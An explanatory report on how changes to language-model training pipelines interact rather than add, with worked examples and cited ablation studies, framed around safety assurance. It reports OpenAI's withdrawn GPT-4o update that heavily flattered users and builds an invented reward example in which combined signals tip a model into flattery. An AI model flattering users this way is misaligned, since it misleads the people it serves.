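# How Changes to Training Data, Code and Hyperparameters Interact, and What That Means for Safety Assurance

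## What it means for training changes to add up or interact

A large language model generates text, and most of its behavior comes from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. The training pipeline is everything that determines the trained model: data, code, numerical settings, the scores that reward some outputs over others, and the order of the training stages. Developers change their pipelines all the time. Often they try each change on its own, keep the ones that look good, and then train a single model with all of them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this routine for ChatGPT. It is a post-mortem of an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which the company withdrew within days because the updated model flattered users so heavily.

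When the effects of training changes add up, a developer can test each change separately and predict the joint result by summing the separate effects. But sometimes the effect of one change depends on whether another is present. Testing each change more carefully on its own doesn't help predict the joint result in that case, because none of those tests includes the combination.

### What goes into a pipeline

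The K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open language models, describes a current training pipeline from start to finish. In pre-training, the largest model learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and other material. Mid-training continued this task on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen data, with much longer documents. For post-training, the team first used reinforcement learning to make five specialist versions of the model. In this method, the model attempts a task, a verifier scores the outcome, and an update makes successful behavior more likely. The team then merged the specialists into one model and finished with supervised fine-tuning, which is training on demonstrations. Each stage after pre-training started from a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) produced by the previous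 stage.

Developers make choices at every stage of training. The data recipe sets which documents the model sees and in what proportions. Hyperparameters are numbers set by the developers rather than learned by the model, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the model's parameters. The code implements these choices and may contain bugs. Reinforcement learning usually uses several reward signals, which are scores used to make some outputs more likely than others. OpenAI lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, and notes that the relative weighting of the signals also shapes the model. The order of the stages matters too. When the K2 Team applied its mathematics training to a late mid-training checkpoint of its smallest model, the variety of the model's outputs collapsed, so the team alternated mathematics with coding instead.

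Two more terms, loss and random seed, come up in nearly every experiment. Loss is the number that training reduces. In pre-training, it measures how badly the model predicts the next token. A random seed is the starting value for the pseudo-random numbers in a run, which can set the model's initial parameters and the order of its data. Changing only the seed gives a slightly different model. Fixing the seed doesn't remove all the variation, because graphics processors don't always carry out parallel arithmetic in the same order (Krishnamachari, 2026, *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*).

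### Adding a change and removing a change

To measure a change's effect, a developer needs a baseline pipeline to compare against. An ablation is an experiment that removes or alters one part of a pipeline to measure what that part contributes. The developer can add one change to the baseline or remove one change from the full recipe (a "leave-one-out" ablation).

The two results can differ widely, so they are not interchangeable estimates of the change's effect. Suppose two data filters remove the same spam. Adding either filter to the baseline helps, but removing either one from the full recipe does nothing because the other still catches the spam. A developer who looked only at the leave-one-out results could conclude that both filters are useless.

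The opposite case is a pair of components that help only together. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) cites this possibility as a reason to test combinations of its components, since ablating one factor at a time would not reveal such a pair. Adding either component alone yields no gain, but removing either from the full recipe eliminates the entire gain, so the contributions measured by removal sum to twice the actual gain.

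For example, *UniSD* (2026) trains a language model with a version of itself as the teacher. The full recipe reached 85.0% accuracy on a set of science questions. Removing one of its five components, a step that reweights training examples by agreement, cut accuracy to 81.5%, the same as the raw model's score. This 3.5-point difference is conditional on the other four components, as *UniSD* states, so it does not prove that the component would add 3.5 points by itself.

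Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a guide to training language models, recommends a rolling baseline, in which the developer tests a change, keeps it if it helps, and tests the next change against the updated version. The guide warns that components "often interact in nonlinear ways" and that nobody has the compute to explore every interaction. A rolling baseline has an advantage over testing all the changes in parallel, because it leaves the developer with a trained and measured model that contains every accepted change. But the measured benefit of each change depends on the order of testing, and two changes that help only in combination are never accepted, because whichever is tested first shows no benefit.

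### Measuring an interaction

A little notation makes the disagreement exact. Take two changes, A and B, and an outcome Y, which could be the loss, a test score or the rate of some behavior. There are four pipelines to train, with outcomes Y(neither), Y(A), Y(B) and Y(both). Adding A to the baseline has the effect Y(A) − Y(neither). Adding A when B is already there has the effect Y(both) − Y(B). Subtract the first from the second:

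**interaction = Y(both) − Y(A) − Y(B) + Y(neither)**

The interaction between two changes is the amount by which the effect of one differs when the other is present. This amount is the same whichever change is treated as modifying the other. When it is zero, the changes are additive, meaning their joint effect equals the sum of their separate effects.

The expression is standard well outside machine learning. VanderWeele and Knol (2014), in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, give it for epidemiology, and *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* gives it for trials of two treatments. *CONCORD-Rec* (2026), a paper on recommendation systems, uses it with a third component held fixed, because the interaction between two changes may depend on a third.

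Now suppose that a model shows an unwanted behavior, say agreeing with a user's false statement, at these rates:

| | Without B | With B |
|---|---|---|
| **Without A** | 2% | 3% |
| **With A** | 3% | 12% |

Each change alone raises the rate by one percentage point, from 2% to 3%, so if the effects simply added up, the model with both changes would have a rate of 2 + 1 + 1 = 4%. Its actual rate is 12%, so the interaction is 12 − 3 − 3 + 2 = 8 points. A developer who had trained only the baseline and the two single-change models would have no evidence of this interaction.

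The main effect of a change is its average effect over the settings of the other changes in an experiment. In the table, A adds 1 point without B and 9 points with B, so its main effect is 5 points, which is not its effect in either case.

In real experiments, too, a change's effect when tested alone can differ from its average effect across combinations. In *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, Sengupta (2026) trained small language models with a balanced selection of 16 of the 32 possible combinations of five changes. One change added an attention gate, which scales part of the signal inside the model, and made other layers narrower to compensate. Added alone to the baseline, the gate lowered the loss by 0.019 nats per token (a nat is a unit of loss based on natural logarithms). On average across the selected combinations, it raised the loss by 0.0018, which is too small to distinguish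 from zero. The comparison with the baseline used a single seed, but repeated runs in the study had a standard deviation of only 0.0036, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap. A developer who tested the gate alone would probably have kept it. Sengupta does not identify which of the other changes reduces its benefit.

Conventions for reporting interactions differ by a factor of two. Sengupta reports a pairwise contrast that is half the interaction defined above. A contrast of 0.012 therefore means that one change alters the benefit of the other by about 0.024, if effects involving three or more changes are negligible. Because the formula combines four separately trained models, random differences between seeds can look like an interaction.

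### Dependence on scale

Whether two changes interact can depend on whether their effects are measured in percentage points or as ratios. Suppose the behavior occurs in 2% of answers at baseline, 4% with either change alone and 8% with both. In percentage points, each change adds 2, so additivity predicts 6% with both, and the interaction is 2 points. As ratios, each change doubles the rate and the two together quadruple it, so there is no interaction. The multiplicative counterpart of the formula is Y(both) × Y(neither) ÷ [Y(A) × Y(B)], which equals 1 when there is no interaction. Here it is 8 × 2 ÷ (4 × 4) = 1.

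The same holds for other numbers. If A raises the rate by *a*, B raises it by *b*, and the effects add exactly, then the multiplicative measure is 1 − *ab* ÷ [Y(A) × Y(B)], which equals 1 only if *a* or *b* is zero. So if both changes have an effect, they must interact on at least one of the two scales, as VanderWeele and Knol point out. Saying that two changes do or don't interact is therefore close to uninformative without specifying the scale.

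The sign of an interaction can also depend on whether effects are added or multiplied. In data that VanderWeele and Knol use, the risk of lung cancer was 0.11% for people who neither smoked nor had asbestos exposure, 0.95% for those who only smoked, 0.67% for those who only had asbestos exposure and 4.50% for those with both. That last risk is far higher than the 1.51% predicted by adding the separate effects, but lower than the roughly 5.8% predicted by multiplying them.

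The right scale depends on how the number will be used. VanderWeele and Knol argue that public health needs the additive scale because it shows how many people are affected. Removing asbestos from smokers' homes first would save more lives, even though the risk ratio for asbestos is higher among non-smokers. The same reasoning applies to a model in use. Over a million answers, the 2-4-4-8 case produces 80,000 instances of the behavior, while summing the separate effects predicts 60,000. The extra 20,000 instances still occur, even though multiplying the ratios predicts them. Ratios could still predict better if the effects of certain kinds of changes tend to multiply.

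The table with 12% in its corner is stronger evidence of an interaction. Multiplying the separate effects predicts 4.5%, so the combined result differs from the prediction whether the effects are added or multiplied.

### Accumulation and thresholds

A combined model can go wrong even if none of the changes interact. Suppose that ten changes each raise the rate of the unwanted behavior by one percentage point, and that the effects add. The rate climbs from 2% to 12%, the same increase that two interacting changes produced in the table. This is accumulation, the build-up of many small effects into a large one.

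Unlike an interaction, accumulation can be foreseen by adding up the results of the separate tests. But a one-point rise is easy to miss. With 1,000 sampled answers from each model, the difference between 2% and 3% has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so the test will often find no significant difference. Krishnamachari warns that such a result is not evidence that the models are equivalent, because a test that is too small can miss a real difference. He recommends declaring in advance the largest difference that would count as "the same", then checking that the whole confidence interval falls within it. The developer still has to add up the differences, because ten changes that each stay within a one-point margin can together raise the rate by as much as ten points.

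The effects of training changes can add exactly on an internal tendency that nobody measures directly, even when their effects on the observed rate of a behavior don't add. This can happen when the model shows the behavior whenever the tendency, plus random variation from one answer to the next, exceeds a threshold. For example, if the variation is normally distributed, the rate starts at 2%, and each change moves the tendency 0.3 standard deviations toward the threshold, then one change raises the rate to about 4%. Ten changes raise it to about 83%, whereas adding up the separate rises would predict 22%.

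Whether these changes interact or just add up depends on what is measured. They interact strongly in their effect on visible behavior, but their effects on the hidden tendency add up, since no change altered what any other did to it. Behavior changes abruptly when the combined effect crosses the threshold.

A threshold does not explain every surprise, though. The same normal model, applied to the two-by-two table's rates of 2%, 3% and 3%, predicts a rate of about 4.4% when both changes are made. A rate of 12% would require the changes to alter each other's effect on the tendency, or the random variation to have a quite different shape.

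Removing one change has a different effect in each case. The rate falls from 12% to 11% with the ten additive changes, and from 12% to 3% with the two interacting changes. In the threshold example it falls from 83% to about 74%, a drop of about nine points, although the change added only two points when it was tested alone.

### Side effects

A single change can also alter an outcome it was not meant to affect. This is a side effect rather than an interaction, which requires at least two changes. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, took a partly trained model of 1.5 billion parameters, trained it briefly on the answers to one benchmark (a standard set of test questions), and measured its accuracy on a series of benchmarks. Training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, raised accuracy on the separate ARC-Challenge set by 6.2 points.

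Bordt and Pawelczyk also trained the model on the answers to all the benchmarks at once. On average, scores rose more than when the model had seen only the answers to the benchmark being scored. They treat this as a sign of dependence, because they call a set of experiments independent only if each outcome has the same distribution whichever of the others are run alongside it. The effects could still be additive, however. ARC-Challenge could gain the boost from its own answers plus the 6.2 points that spill over from ARC-Easy, and the total would exceed the boost from its own answers alone. There would be an interaction only if the joint rise differed from the sum of all the separate rises, including spillovers.

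When the spillovers are close to zero, the two comparisons give nearly the same result. Bordt and Pawelczyk ran ten experiments inside one training run, on topics from memorization to mathematical reasoning. Among nearly all of them, the spillovers were small and statistically insignificant, and the joint results gave no evidence that the experiments depended on one another.

Safety testing has to handle side effects and interactions differently. A wider set of evaluations on a single change can catch its side effects, if someone thinks to measure the right outcome. But even the widest set can't measure an interaction, because Y(both) requires a model that has both changes.

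## Why training can make changes interact

Training lowers the loss by moving the model's parameters in small steps. The loss is a curved function of those parameters, and this curvature is enough to make two changes interact, even over a single step.

### A single step of training

A gradient is a list of slopes, one per parameter, showing how fast a loss rises as that parameter increases. In the simplest form of training, each step multiplies the gradient of the training loss by the learning rate η and subtracts the result from the parameters. The developer then checks the validation loss, which is the loss on data kept out of training. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, approximate the result of one step with a Taylor expansion, which uses only the slope and curvature at the starting point:

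**change in validation loss ≈ −η g·v + ½η² vᵀHv**

Here *g* is the gradient of the validation loss and *v* is the gradient of the training loss. *H*, the Hessian, is a table of curvatures, which show how the slope for each parameter changes as any parameter moves. The first term is the gain from going downhill, and the second corrects for the slope changing along the way.

Wang and colleagues call this setting "highly simplified" and use it to compare rival datasets, but it also covers combined changes. Suppose change A adds *a* to the training gradient and change B adds *b*. The first-order terms, −η g·a and −η g·b, simply add. The second-order term has an extra part:

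**½η² (a + b)ᵀH(a + b) = ½η² aᵀHa + ½η² bᵀHb + η² aᵀHb**

The last part, η² aᵀHb, is the interaction. The baseline pipeline also has a training gradient, but that gradient cancels when the four outcomes go into the interaction formula.

A model with one parameter shows how much the extra part can matter. Its validation gradient is 1, its curvature is 30, and *a* = *b* = 0.5, with no other training gradient. The table gives the change in loss at two learning rates.

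| | η = 0.1 | η = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| **Either change alone** | −0.0125 | −0.0046 |
| **Sum of the separate effects** | −0.0250 | −0.0093 |
| **Both changes together** | +0.0500 | −0.0085 |

At the higher rate, each change alone improves the model, but the two together make it worse because they overshoot too far. The lowest point of the loss is about 0.033 away from the start. Either change alone moves the parameter by 0.05, which is slightly past the lowest point but still leaves the loss below its starting value. Both together move it by 0.1, which raises the loss above its starting value.

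Cutting the learning rate tenfold reduces the first-order terms tenfold but the interaction a hundredfold, from 0.075 to 0.00075. At the lower rate, the combined effect is therefore close to the sum of the separate effects.

A change to the learning rate can interact with a change to the data. Suppose one dataset gives a training gradient of 0.5 and another gives a gradient of 1. At a learning rate of 0.01, the second dataset is better because it lowers the loss by 0.0085, compared with 0.0046 for the first. At a learning rate of 0.1, the second is worse because it raises the loss by 0.05, while the first lowers it by 0.0125. Wang and colleagues offer this as the intuition for their experiments, in which small changes to the learning rate reversed the ranking of data recipes.

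With more than one parameter, the interaction depends on the directions in which the two changes push the model, as well as how far they push it. It is zero if the curvature doesn't link those directions. It can also be negative, in which case the combined model has a lower loss than the separate tests predict.

The number of changes matters too. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) applies the same algebra to groups of training examples, splitting the second-order term into a "self" contribution from each example and a "cross" contribution from each pair. Ten changes have ten self contributions and 45 cross contributions. If ten changes like those in the table all push in the same direction at η = 0.01, their separate effects sum to −0.046, but their joint effect is only −0.0125. So the effects of two small changes can add almost perfectly while the effects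 of ten changes of the same size do not. Changes that all push in the same direction are an unfavorable case, and in a large model the cross terms may partly cancel.

### What one step leaves out

A full training run has many thousands of steps. After the first step, change A has moved the parameters, so the data introduced by change B produce a different gradient than they would have without A. Over a run, *a* and *b*, which are fixed in the one-step calculation, come to depend on each other, and the curvature changes too. These interactions could build up or cancel out.

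Many optimizers (the algorithms that turn gradients into updates) also rescale each gradient using the history of earlier ones, so the update for two gradients added together isn't the sum of the updates for each. Some changes don't work by adding a gradient. For example, a wider layer gives the model different parameters, and a smaller token budget ends training earlier.

The expansion therefore shows why changes can interact under ordinary conditions, but not how large the interactions will be in a given run. To rank datasets, Wang and colleagues recommend training proxy models (small models used to predict how a choice will work in a large one) with very small learning rates. If a developer used such runs to test whether changes combine safely, the low learning rate would suppress the terms that make changes interact, so the test could understate the interactions.

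### Competing reward signals

Reinforcement learning can produce an interaction even when the rewards add exactly. Suppose, as an invented example, that the primary reward signal gives a flattering answer −1 relative to a plain one, and the developer wants to add three new signals that each give flattery +0.4. The total reward for flattery is −0.6 with one new signal, −0.2 with two and +0.2 with all three.

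A model that maximizes its reward gives plain answers in the first two cases and flattering ones in the third. Testing the signals individually or in pairs does not reveal this switch, because the interaction involves all three. The reward changes by the same 0.4 each time, but flattering answers earn the most reward only once the total crosses zero.

Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which makes the transition more gradual. When training reaches the best trade-off between reward and penalty, the odds of flattery equal their starting value multiplied by e^(reward ÷ penalty weight). The results below assume that flattering and plain answers start out equally likely and that the penalty weight is 0.2.

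| New signals | Total reward for flattery | Flattering answers without a penalty | Flattering answers with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.0 | 0% | 0.7% |
| 1 | −0.6 | 0% | 4.7% |
| 2 | −0.2 | 0% | 27% |
| 3 | +0.2 | 100% | 73% |

With the penalty, a careful developer could notice that adding one signal raises the share of flattering answers from 0.7% to 4.7%. But adding three such rises to the starting 0.7% predicts about 13%, and the actual share with all three signals is 73%. This is another case of the threshold effect described earlier, because each signal raises the logarithm of the odds by exactly 2.

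OpenAI gives a similar explanation for the sycophantic GPT-4o update. It believes that its changes together weakened a primary reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

### Redundancy and dependence

Two changes are redundant if they provide the same benefit, like the two data filters that caught the same spam, so their joint benefit is smaller than the sum of their separate benefits. Dependence is the opposite, where one change works only if another is present. Suppose a developer adds long documents to the training data, but the code cuts every document off after a few thousand tokens. The new data do little until someone changes the code. A developer who tests the data alone may judge them harmless, keep them, and then be surprised by their effect when the code changes.

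Redundancy is more worrying when the developer is removing things. Suppose that examples of refusals in the fine-tuning data and a safety signal in reinforcement learning are each enough to make a model refuse dangerous requests. Removing either one alone would leave the model's behavior unchanged, but removing both would end the refusals. A developer who tested each removal separately would therefore approve both.

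*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of redundancy in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. The study used sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", which should end with "Mary". The model relies on attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. Earlier work had identified three primary heads that help write the correct name and eight backup heads. Gong and colleagues switched off different sets of heads and measured the answer margin, which is the model's raw score for the correct name minus its score for the wrong one. The intact model had a margin of 2.57.

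| Heads removed | Drop predicted by summing single removals | Actual drop |
|---|---|---|
| **3 primary heads** | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| **8 backup heads** | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| **All 11** | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing all eleven heads together did almost twice as much damage as the sum of the damage from removing each one alone. For a random set of eleven heads, the damage was approximately additive, so the number of heads removed doesn't by itself explain the excess. When the primary heads were removed, the backup heads' direct contribution to the correct answer rose from 0.57 to 1.68.

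These results come from removing parts of a trained network without retraining it, so they don't estimate how often changes to a training pipeline are redundant. They do show that removing a single component can be very misleading when a system has backups. Gong and colleagues also prove that a fully dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component in every test run on it while the model is intact. The difference appears only after the primary component is removed.

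A second proof applies beyond attention heads because it uses only the algebra of parts being present or absent. It shows that the difference between a component's effect in the intact model and its effect after a set of other components is removed equals the sum of all its interactions with that set, including those involving three or more components. A developer can apply this to a pipeline by comparing a change's effect when added to the baseline with its effect when added to all the other changes. The difference is the sum of its interactions with them. A large difference proves that interactions exist, but a difference of zero doesn't rule them out, since positive and negative interactions can cancel.

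### Why the effects of training data often add

The same Taylor expansion implies that the effects of small enough changes nearly add, because the first-order terms dominate. Experiments on training data suggest that many realistic changes are small enough.

In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) tested this on image classifiers. They trained 300,000 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training images in ten classes. For each test image, they measured the margin between a network's score for the correct class and its highest score for a wrong one. They then fitted a separate linear formula for each test image, which gives every training image a weight and predicts the margin by adding up the weights of the images the network was trained on. These formulas have no interaction terms.

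On new random halves, the correlation between the predictions and the actual average margins was above 0.99. A harder test was to remove between 10 and 1,280 images chosen by several methods, most of which picked images likely to matter for the test image. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was still 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on a set of satellite images.

This is strong evidence that the effects of individual training images mostly add, even though the network and its training are nonlinear. Each effect is small, but together they can change the network's answer. For about half of a sample of test images, Ilyas and colleagues estimated that removing 250 or fewer well-chosen training images would make the network misclassify that image.

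They also warn that the best formula might not be linear, and they don't expect accurate predictions for every possible subset. Each reported margin is an average over 100 networks trained on the same subset, so the margins don't show how individual models differ.

Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues (2022) explain in *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* that if a linear formula accurately predicts a model's output from which training examples are present, then interactions between examples are small on average across random training sets. Any output that depends on which examples are present can be written as a constant, plus a term for each example, a term for each pair, and so on up to the whole set. When each example is included at random and independently, the mean squared error of the best linear formula is exactly the sum of the squared coefficients for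 pairs and larger groups. A rare combination can still have a large interaction, because it contributes little to the average.

Saunshi and colleagues also explain why the fit might be good, using a property called noise stability. Imagine training on two random datasets that overlap a little more than chance would produce. If the two models give similar outputs, interactions can't account for much:

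**share of the output due to interactions ≤ (1 − h) ÷ (1 − ρ²)**

Here ρ is the correlation between the two datasets' membership, and the stability *h* is the average product of the two outputs divided by the average squared output. If ρ = 0.05 and *h* = 0.9, the interaction share is at most about 10%. Using a more precise method, Saunshi and colleagues estimated that this share was below 10% for almost half of 1,000 test images.

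The result is less reassuring than it sounds, because the denominator includes the constant part of the output. An image that the network classifies confidently whatever data it was trained on will have a low interaction share, even if the data's small effects aren't additive. The fit was much worse for images near the decision boundary, where the network scores competing classes almost equally and a modest change to the training data is most likely to change its answer.

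Whether effects add also depends on the outcome being measured. Saunshi and colleagues consider a test image that the model classifies correctly only if it has seen more than half of a group of related training images. If the group has ten images, each included with probability 0.9, the presence of one image raises the success rate by only 0.7 percentage points on average. These effects sum to about 7 points, but removing all ten images lowers the rate from 99.8% to zero. They prove that this kind of gap can grow exponentially with the size of the group. If the threshold is smooth instead of abrupt, the effects add exactly on the log-odds scale, as in the flattery example. Saunshi and colleagues suggest that datamodels may succeed partly because they predict margins instead of probabilities.

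### Linear prediction through a whole run

Later work answers part of the objection that one training step is too simple. *MAGIC* (2025), by Ilyas and Engstrom, computes how an output would respond to a tiny change in the weight given to each training example, following the effect through every step of training. The result, called a metagradient, gives a linear prediction of how removing any subset of examples would change the output. When they removed random 1% subsets of the instruction data for Gemma-2B, a language model from Google, the predicted test losses correlated with the actual ones at 0.97. Existing methods did no better than random guessing. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) explains that a single metagradient is enough for all the subsets because it doesn't depend on which examples are removed.

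So effects can still be additive after thousands of nonlinear training steps. But removing a random 1% of the data is a small change. A new data filter may remove far more, and the documents it removes have something in common, so their effects are more likely to be in the same direction.

*MathaMAGICal* (2026) finds that the validity of the predictions also depends on the training configuration, because the calculation needs training to be smooth (small changes in the data must produce small changes in the result). The scores describe only the run on which they were computed, and rankings of data blocks may not carry over to another random seed. A developer who changes the optimizer and the data together therefore can't assume that a linear prediction made under the old optimizer still holds.

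### Task arithmetic

More evidence for additivity comes from adding changes directly to a model's weights. A task vector is the difference between a model's weights after fine-tuning on a task and its weights before. In task arithmetic, a developer fine-tunes several copies of one model on different tasks, usually scales down the resulting task vectors, and adds them all to the original model's weights.

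*Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard, 2023) tested this on eight image-classification tasks using CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Adding all eight vectors raised average accuracy from 48.4% to 71.4% in the smallest model and from 64.4% to 85.1% in the largest. On average, the smallest combined model kept 77% of the accuracy of the separately fine-tuned models, and the largest kept 89%. Much of the gain survived combination, but not all of it, and the largest model lost less than the smallest.

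Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested whether this happens because fine-tuning changes the weights so little that the network behaves as if it were linear. They applied the same task vectors to a linear approximation of each network. The smallest model's accuracy fell from 71.4% to 57.1%, so the nonlinear parts of the network were contributing to the result.

Their explanation is weight disentanglement. A model has this property if each task vector changes its outputs only on inputs from that vector's task. On a photograph of a car, the model with all eight vectors then behaves exactly like the model with only the car vector, and on inputs outside all eight tasks it behaves like the original model. The changes don't interact because at most one of them affects any given input. *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) uses essentially the same definition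 and looks for ways to construct task vectors that satisfy it.

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues measured departures from this ideal by counting how often the combined model's prediction differed from the single-task model's. The predictions rarely differed close to the original weights, but often differed when the vectors were scaled beyond their full size. Randomly initialized networks lacked weight disentanglement, which emerged during pre-training. These results support additivity for modest fine-tuning changes to an already capable model, but give little reason to expect it for changes to pre-training.

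*Model Merging* (2026) connects task arithmetic to the single training step. After brief fine-tuning, a task vector is approximately a negative gradient, so adding two of them is much like taking one step with the gradient *a* + *b*. With longer fine-tuning, curvature makes the vectors interfere when added. Some current pipelines, including the K2 Team's, use merging.

The assumption of separate inputs is reasonable for photographs of cars and handwritten digits, but not for a broad tendency such as flattery. A model can flatter users on any subject, so two changes that affect flattery will overlap on many prompts, and weight disentanglement gives no reason to expect their effects to add.

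## Experiments that combine changes to architecture, optimizer and code

The evidence for additivity has so far come from removing training examples and from adding fine-tuned weights. A new optimizer or a new kind of layer changes how the model learns from every example, so a developer can't infer from those results whether two such changes will combine well without training a model that has both.

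Sengupta did this with five changes, including the attention gate that lowered the loss when added alone but not on average. Sengupta trained every selected combination twice, with different seeds, so the interactions can be compared with the random variation between runs.

### Sixteen of 32 combinations

The baseline was a small transformer (the standard architecture for language models) with eight layers and about 51.5 million parameters. Each run used about 300 million tokens of web text. The table gives the main effect of each change on the loss, in nats per token, so a negative number is an improvement.

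| Change | What it does | Main effect on loss |
|---|---|---|
| **Experts (E)** | Sends each token to 3 of 32 small networks in a layer, plus one that all tokens share | −0.0983 |
| **Muon (M)** | Replaces AdamW, a widely used optimizer, for most weight matrices | −0.0506 |
| **Hybrid (H)** | Replaces six of the eight attention layers with Gated DeltaNet, which keeps a running memory of fixed size | −0.0365 |
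| **Extra normalization (S)** | Rescales the signal at more points in the network | −0.0194 |
| **Gate (G)** | Scales the output of attention, with narrower layers elsewhere to compensate | +0.0018 |

The experts use about as many parameters per token as the baseline but triple the total number of parameters to 161 million, so some of their gain may come from greater capacity.

Five changes that can each be on or off give 32 possible recipes. Sengupta trained 16 of them: the five with one change, the ten with three changes and the one with all five. This is a fractional factorial experiment, which runs a balanced selection of recipes instead of all of them. Each change is on in eight of the 16 recipes and off in the other eight. Within each group of eight, each of the other changes is on in half the recipes, so the difference in average loss between the two groups gives the change's main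 effect. Every comparison uses all 16 recipes. A developer who adds one change at a time compares only two runs for each change, which makes the standard error almost three times as large.

The drawback is aliasing, which means that some effects can't be separated from one another. The selected recipes with the gate include an even number of the other four changes, while those without it include an odd number. When the two groups are compared, a four-way interaction among the other changes would therefore look like an effect of the gate.

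Statisticians write this selection as

**I = GMSEH**

Each letter stands for a column of numbers, one per recipe, with +1 where the change is on and −1 where it is off. *I* is a column of +1s, so *I* = GMSEH means that the five entries multiply to +1 in every selected recipe. Multiplying both sides by G gives G = MSEH, because G times itself is *I*. The gate's main effect is therefore aliased with the four-way interaction among the other four changes. Multiplying by M as well gives GM = SEH, so the interaction between the gate and Muon is aliased with the three-way interaction among normalization, experts and the hybrid.

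Running the same recipes with more seeds reduces noise but does not separate the aliased effects, which requires testing other combinations of changes. Without those tests, researchers usually assume that interactions among three or more changes are negligible.

### Pairs that reinforce or weaken each other

Sengupta used the repeated runs to estimate a margin of ±0.0043 nats for random variation, adjusted for the study's 15 comparisons. Six of the ten pairwise contrasts fell outside this margin.

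| Pair | Aliased with | Contrast |
|---|---|---|
| **Muon and hybrid** | Gate, normalization, experts | +0.0122 |
| **Gate and Muon** | Normalization, experts, hybrid | +0.0116 |
| **Normalization and experts** | Gate, Muon, hybrid | −0.0111 |
| **Muon and experts** | Gate, normalization, hybrid | −0.0092 |
| **Gate and experts** | Muon, normalization, hybrid | −0.0068 |
| **Gate and normalization** | Muon, experts, hybrid | −0.0052 |

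Lower loss is better, so a negative contrast means that the two changes reinforce each other. The changes reinforce each other in four pairs and work against each other in two.

Muon and the hybrid have the largest contrast. If higher-order effects are negligible, Muon changes the loss by −0.0506 − 0.0122 = −0.063 without the hybrid and by −0.0506 + 0.0122 = −0.038 with it. By the same calculation, the hybrid changes the loss by −0.049 without Muon and by −0.024 with it. The separate gains sum to 0.112 nats, but the two changes together gain 0.087, or 78% of that sum.

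Normalization and experts show the opposite pattern. Normalization lowers the loss by only 0.008 nats without experts, but by 0.031 with them.

The contrasts also give estimates of how much each change contributes when it is added first to the baseline and when it is added last to complete the full recipe. Subtracting a change's four pairwise contrasts from its main effect gives the first estimate, and adding them gives the second.

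| Change | Added to the baseline | Added to the other four |
|---|---|---|
| **Experts** | −0.072 | −0.125 |
| **Muon** | −0.065 | −0.036 |
| **Hybrid** | −0.053 | −0.020 |
| **Extra normalization** | −0.006 | −0.033 |
| **Gate** | +0.001 | +0.003 |

The effects of the five changes applied separately to the baseline sum to −0.194, and the estimated effect of all five together is −0.203. The totals are close because the positive and negative interactions nearly cancel, but each change's contribution still depends on which others are present. Normalization appears to have almost no effect on the baseline, yet in the full recipe it contributes more than the hybrid does.

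These estimates assume that changes interact only in pairs, and the result for the gate can be used to check this. According to the table, the gate alone would raise the loss by 0.001, but Sengupta measured a fall of 0.019. If the runs vary as little as the repeated ones did, this gap is about three times its standard error. Interactions among three or more changes therefore probably matter, at least for the gate. The other estimates could be wrong by a similar amount, so they are more reliable for the pattern than for the exact sizes.

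Repeating the runs changed the findings substantially. With one seed, there are as many effects to estimate as runs, so the noise can't be measured separately. Sengupta initially used Lenth's method, which infers the noise from the spread of the estimated effects by assuming that most of them are zero. This gave an estimated standard deviation of about 0.020 nats between runs, almost six times the 0.0036 found by repetition. At that noise level, only experts, Muon and the hybrid stood out. A developer who stopped there would have found no interactions and no clear benefit from normalization.

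### Savings in compute that don't multiply

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measures improvements by how much computation they save. If a new recipe reaches the same loss with half the computation, its gain is 2×. Researchers who estimate progress in AI usually assume these gains multiply, so a 2× change and a 3× change together give 6×.

Gundlach and colleagues started from a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters and replaced individual components with older versions. They estimated the gain from each newer component by measuring how much extra computation the older version needed. The gain was 1.17× for a newer activation function and 1.44× for a newer way of encoding token positions. Placing normalization before each sub-layer instead of after it gave 1.87×, and a simpler form of normalization gave another 1.09×. The choice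 of learning rate schedule made less than 5% difference. Multiplying the gains from all of these changes gives a predicted combined gain of 3.55×.

They then trained a transformer with all the older components together, and compared both transformers with an LSTM, an earlier kind of network.

| Comparison | Gain predicted by multiplying | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|
| **Older transformer to modern transformer** | 3.55× | 1.33× |
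| **LSTM to modern transformer** | 21.7× | 7.9× |

Both predictions are too high by a factor of about 2.7. Since the LSTM comparison includes the four newer changes (activation function, position encoding, normalization and learning rate schedule), they account for essentially the whole shortfall. Gundlach and colleagues compare replacing one component at a time with replacing all four at once, so the results don't show which of the four interact.

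The size of the shortfall also depends on how Gundlach and colleagues measured the joint gain. The figures of 1.33× and 7.9× come from curves fitted across models of many sizes, while individual training runs give 2.7× and 5.9×. The team did not fit curves for each component separately, so 2.7× may be the fairer number to compare with 3.55×, and the shortfall would then be only about a quarter.

The experiment measured gains by removing components, which can exaggerate the gains. An old component may perform worse in a modern recipe than it did in its original one, because the other parts don't fit it. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The results therefore may not show diminishing returns, where each new component adds less than the one before.

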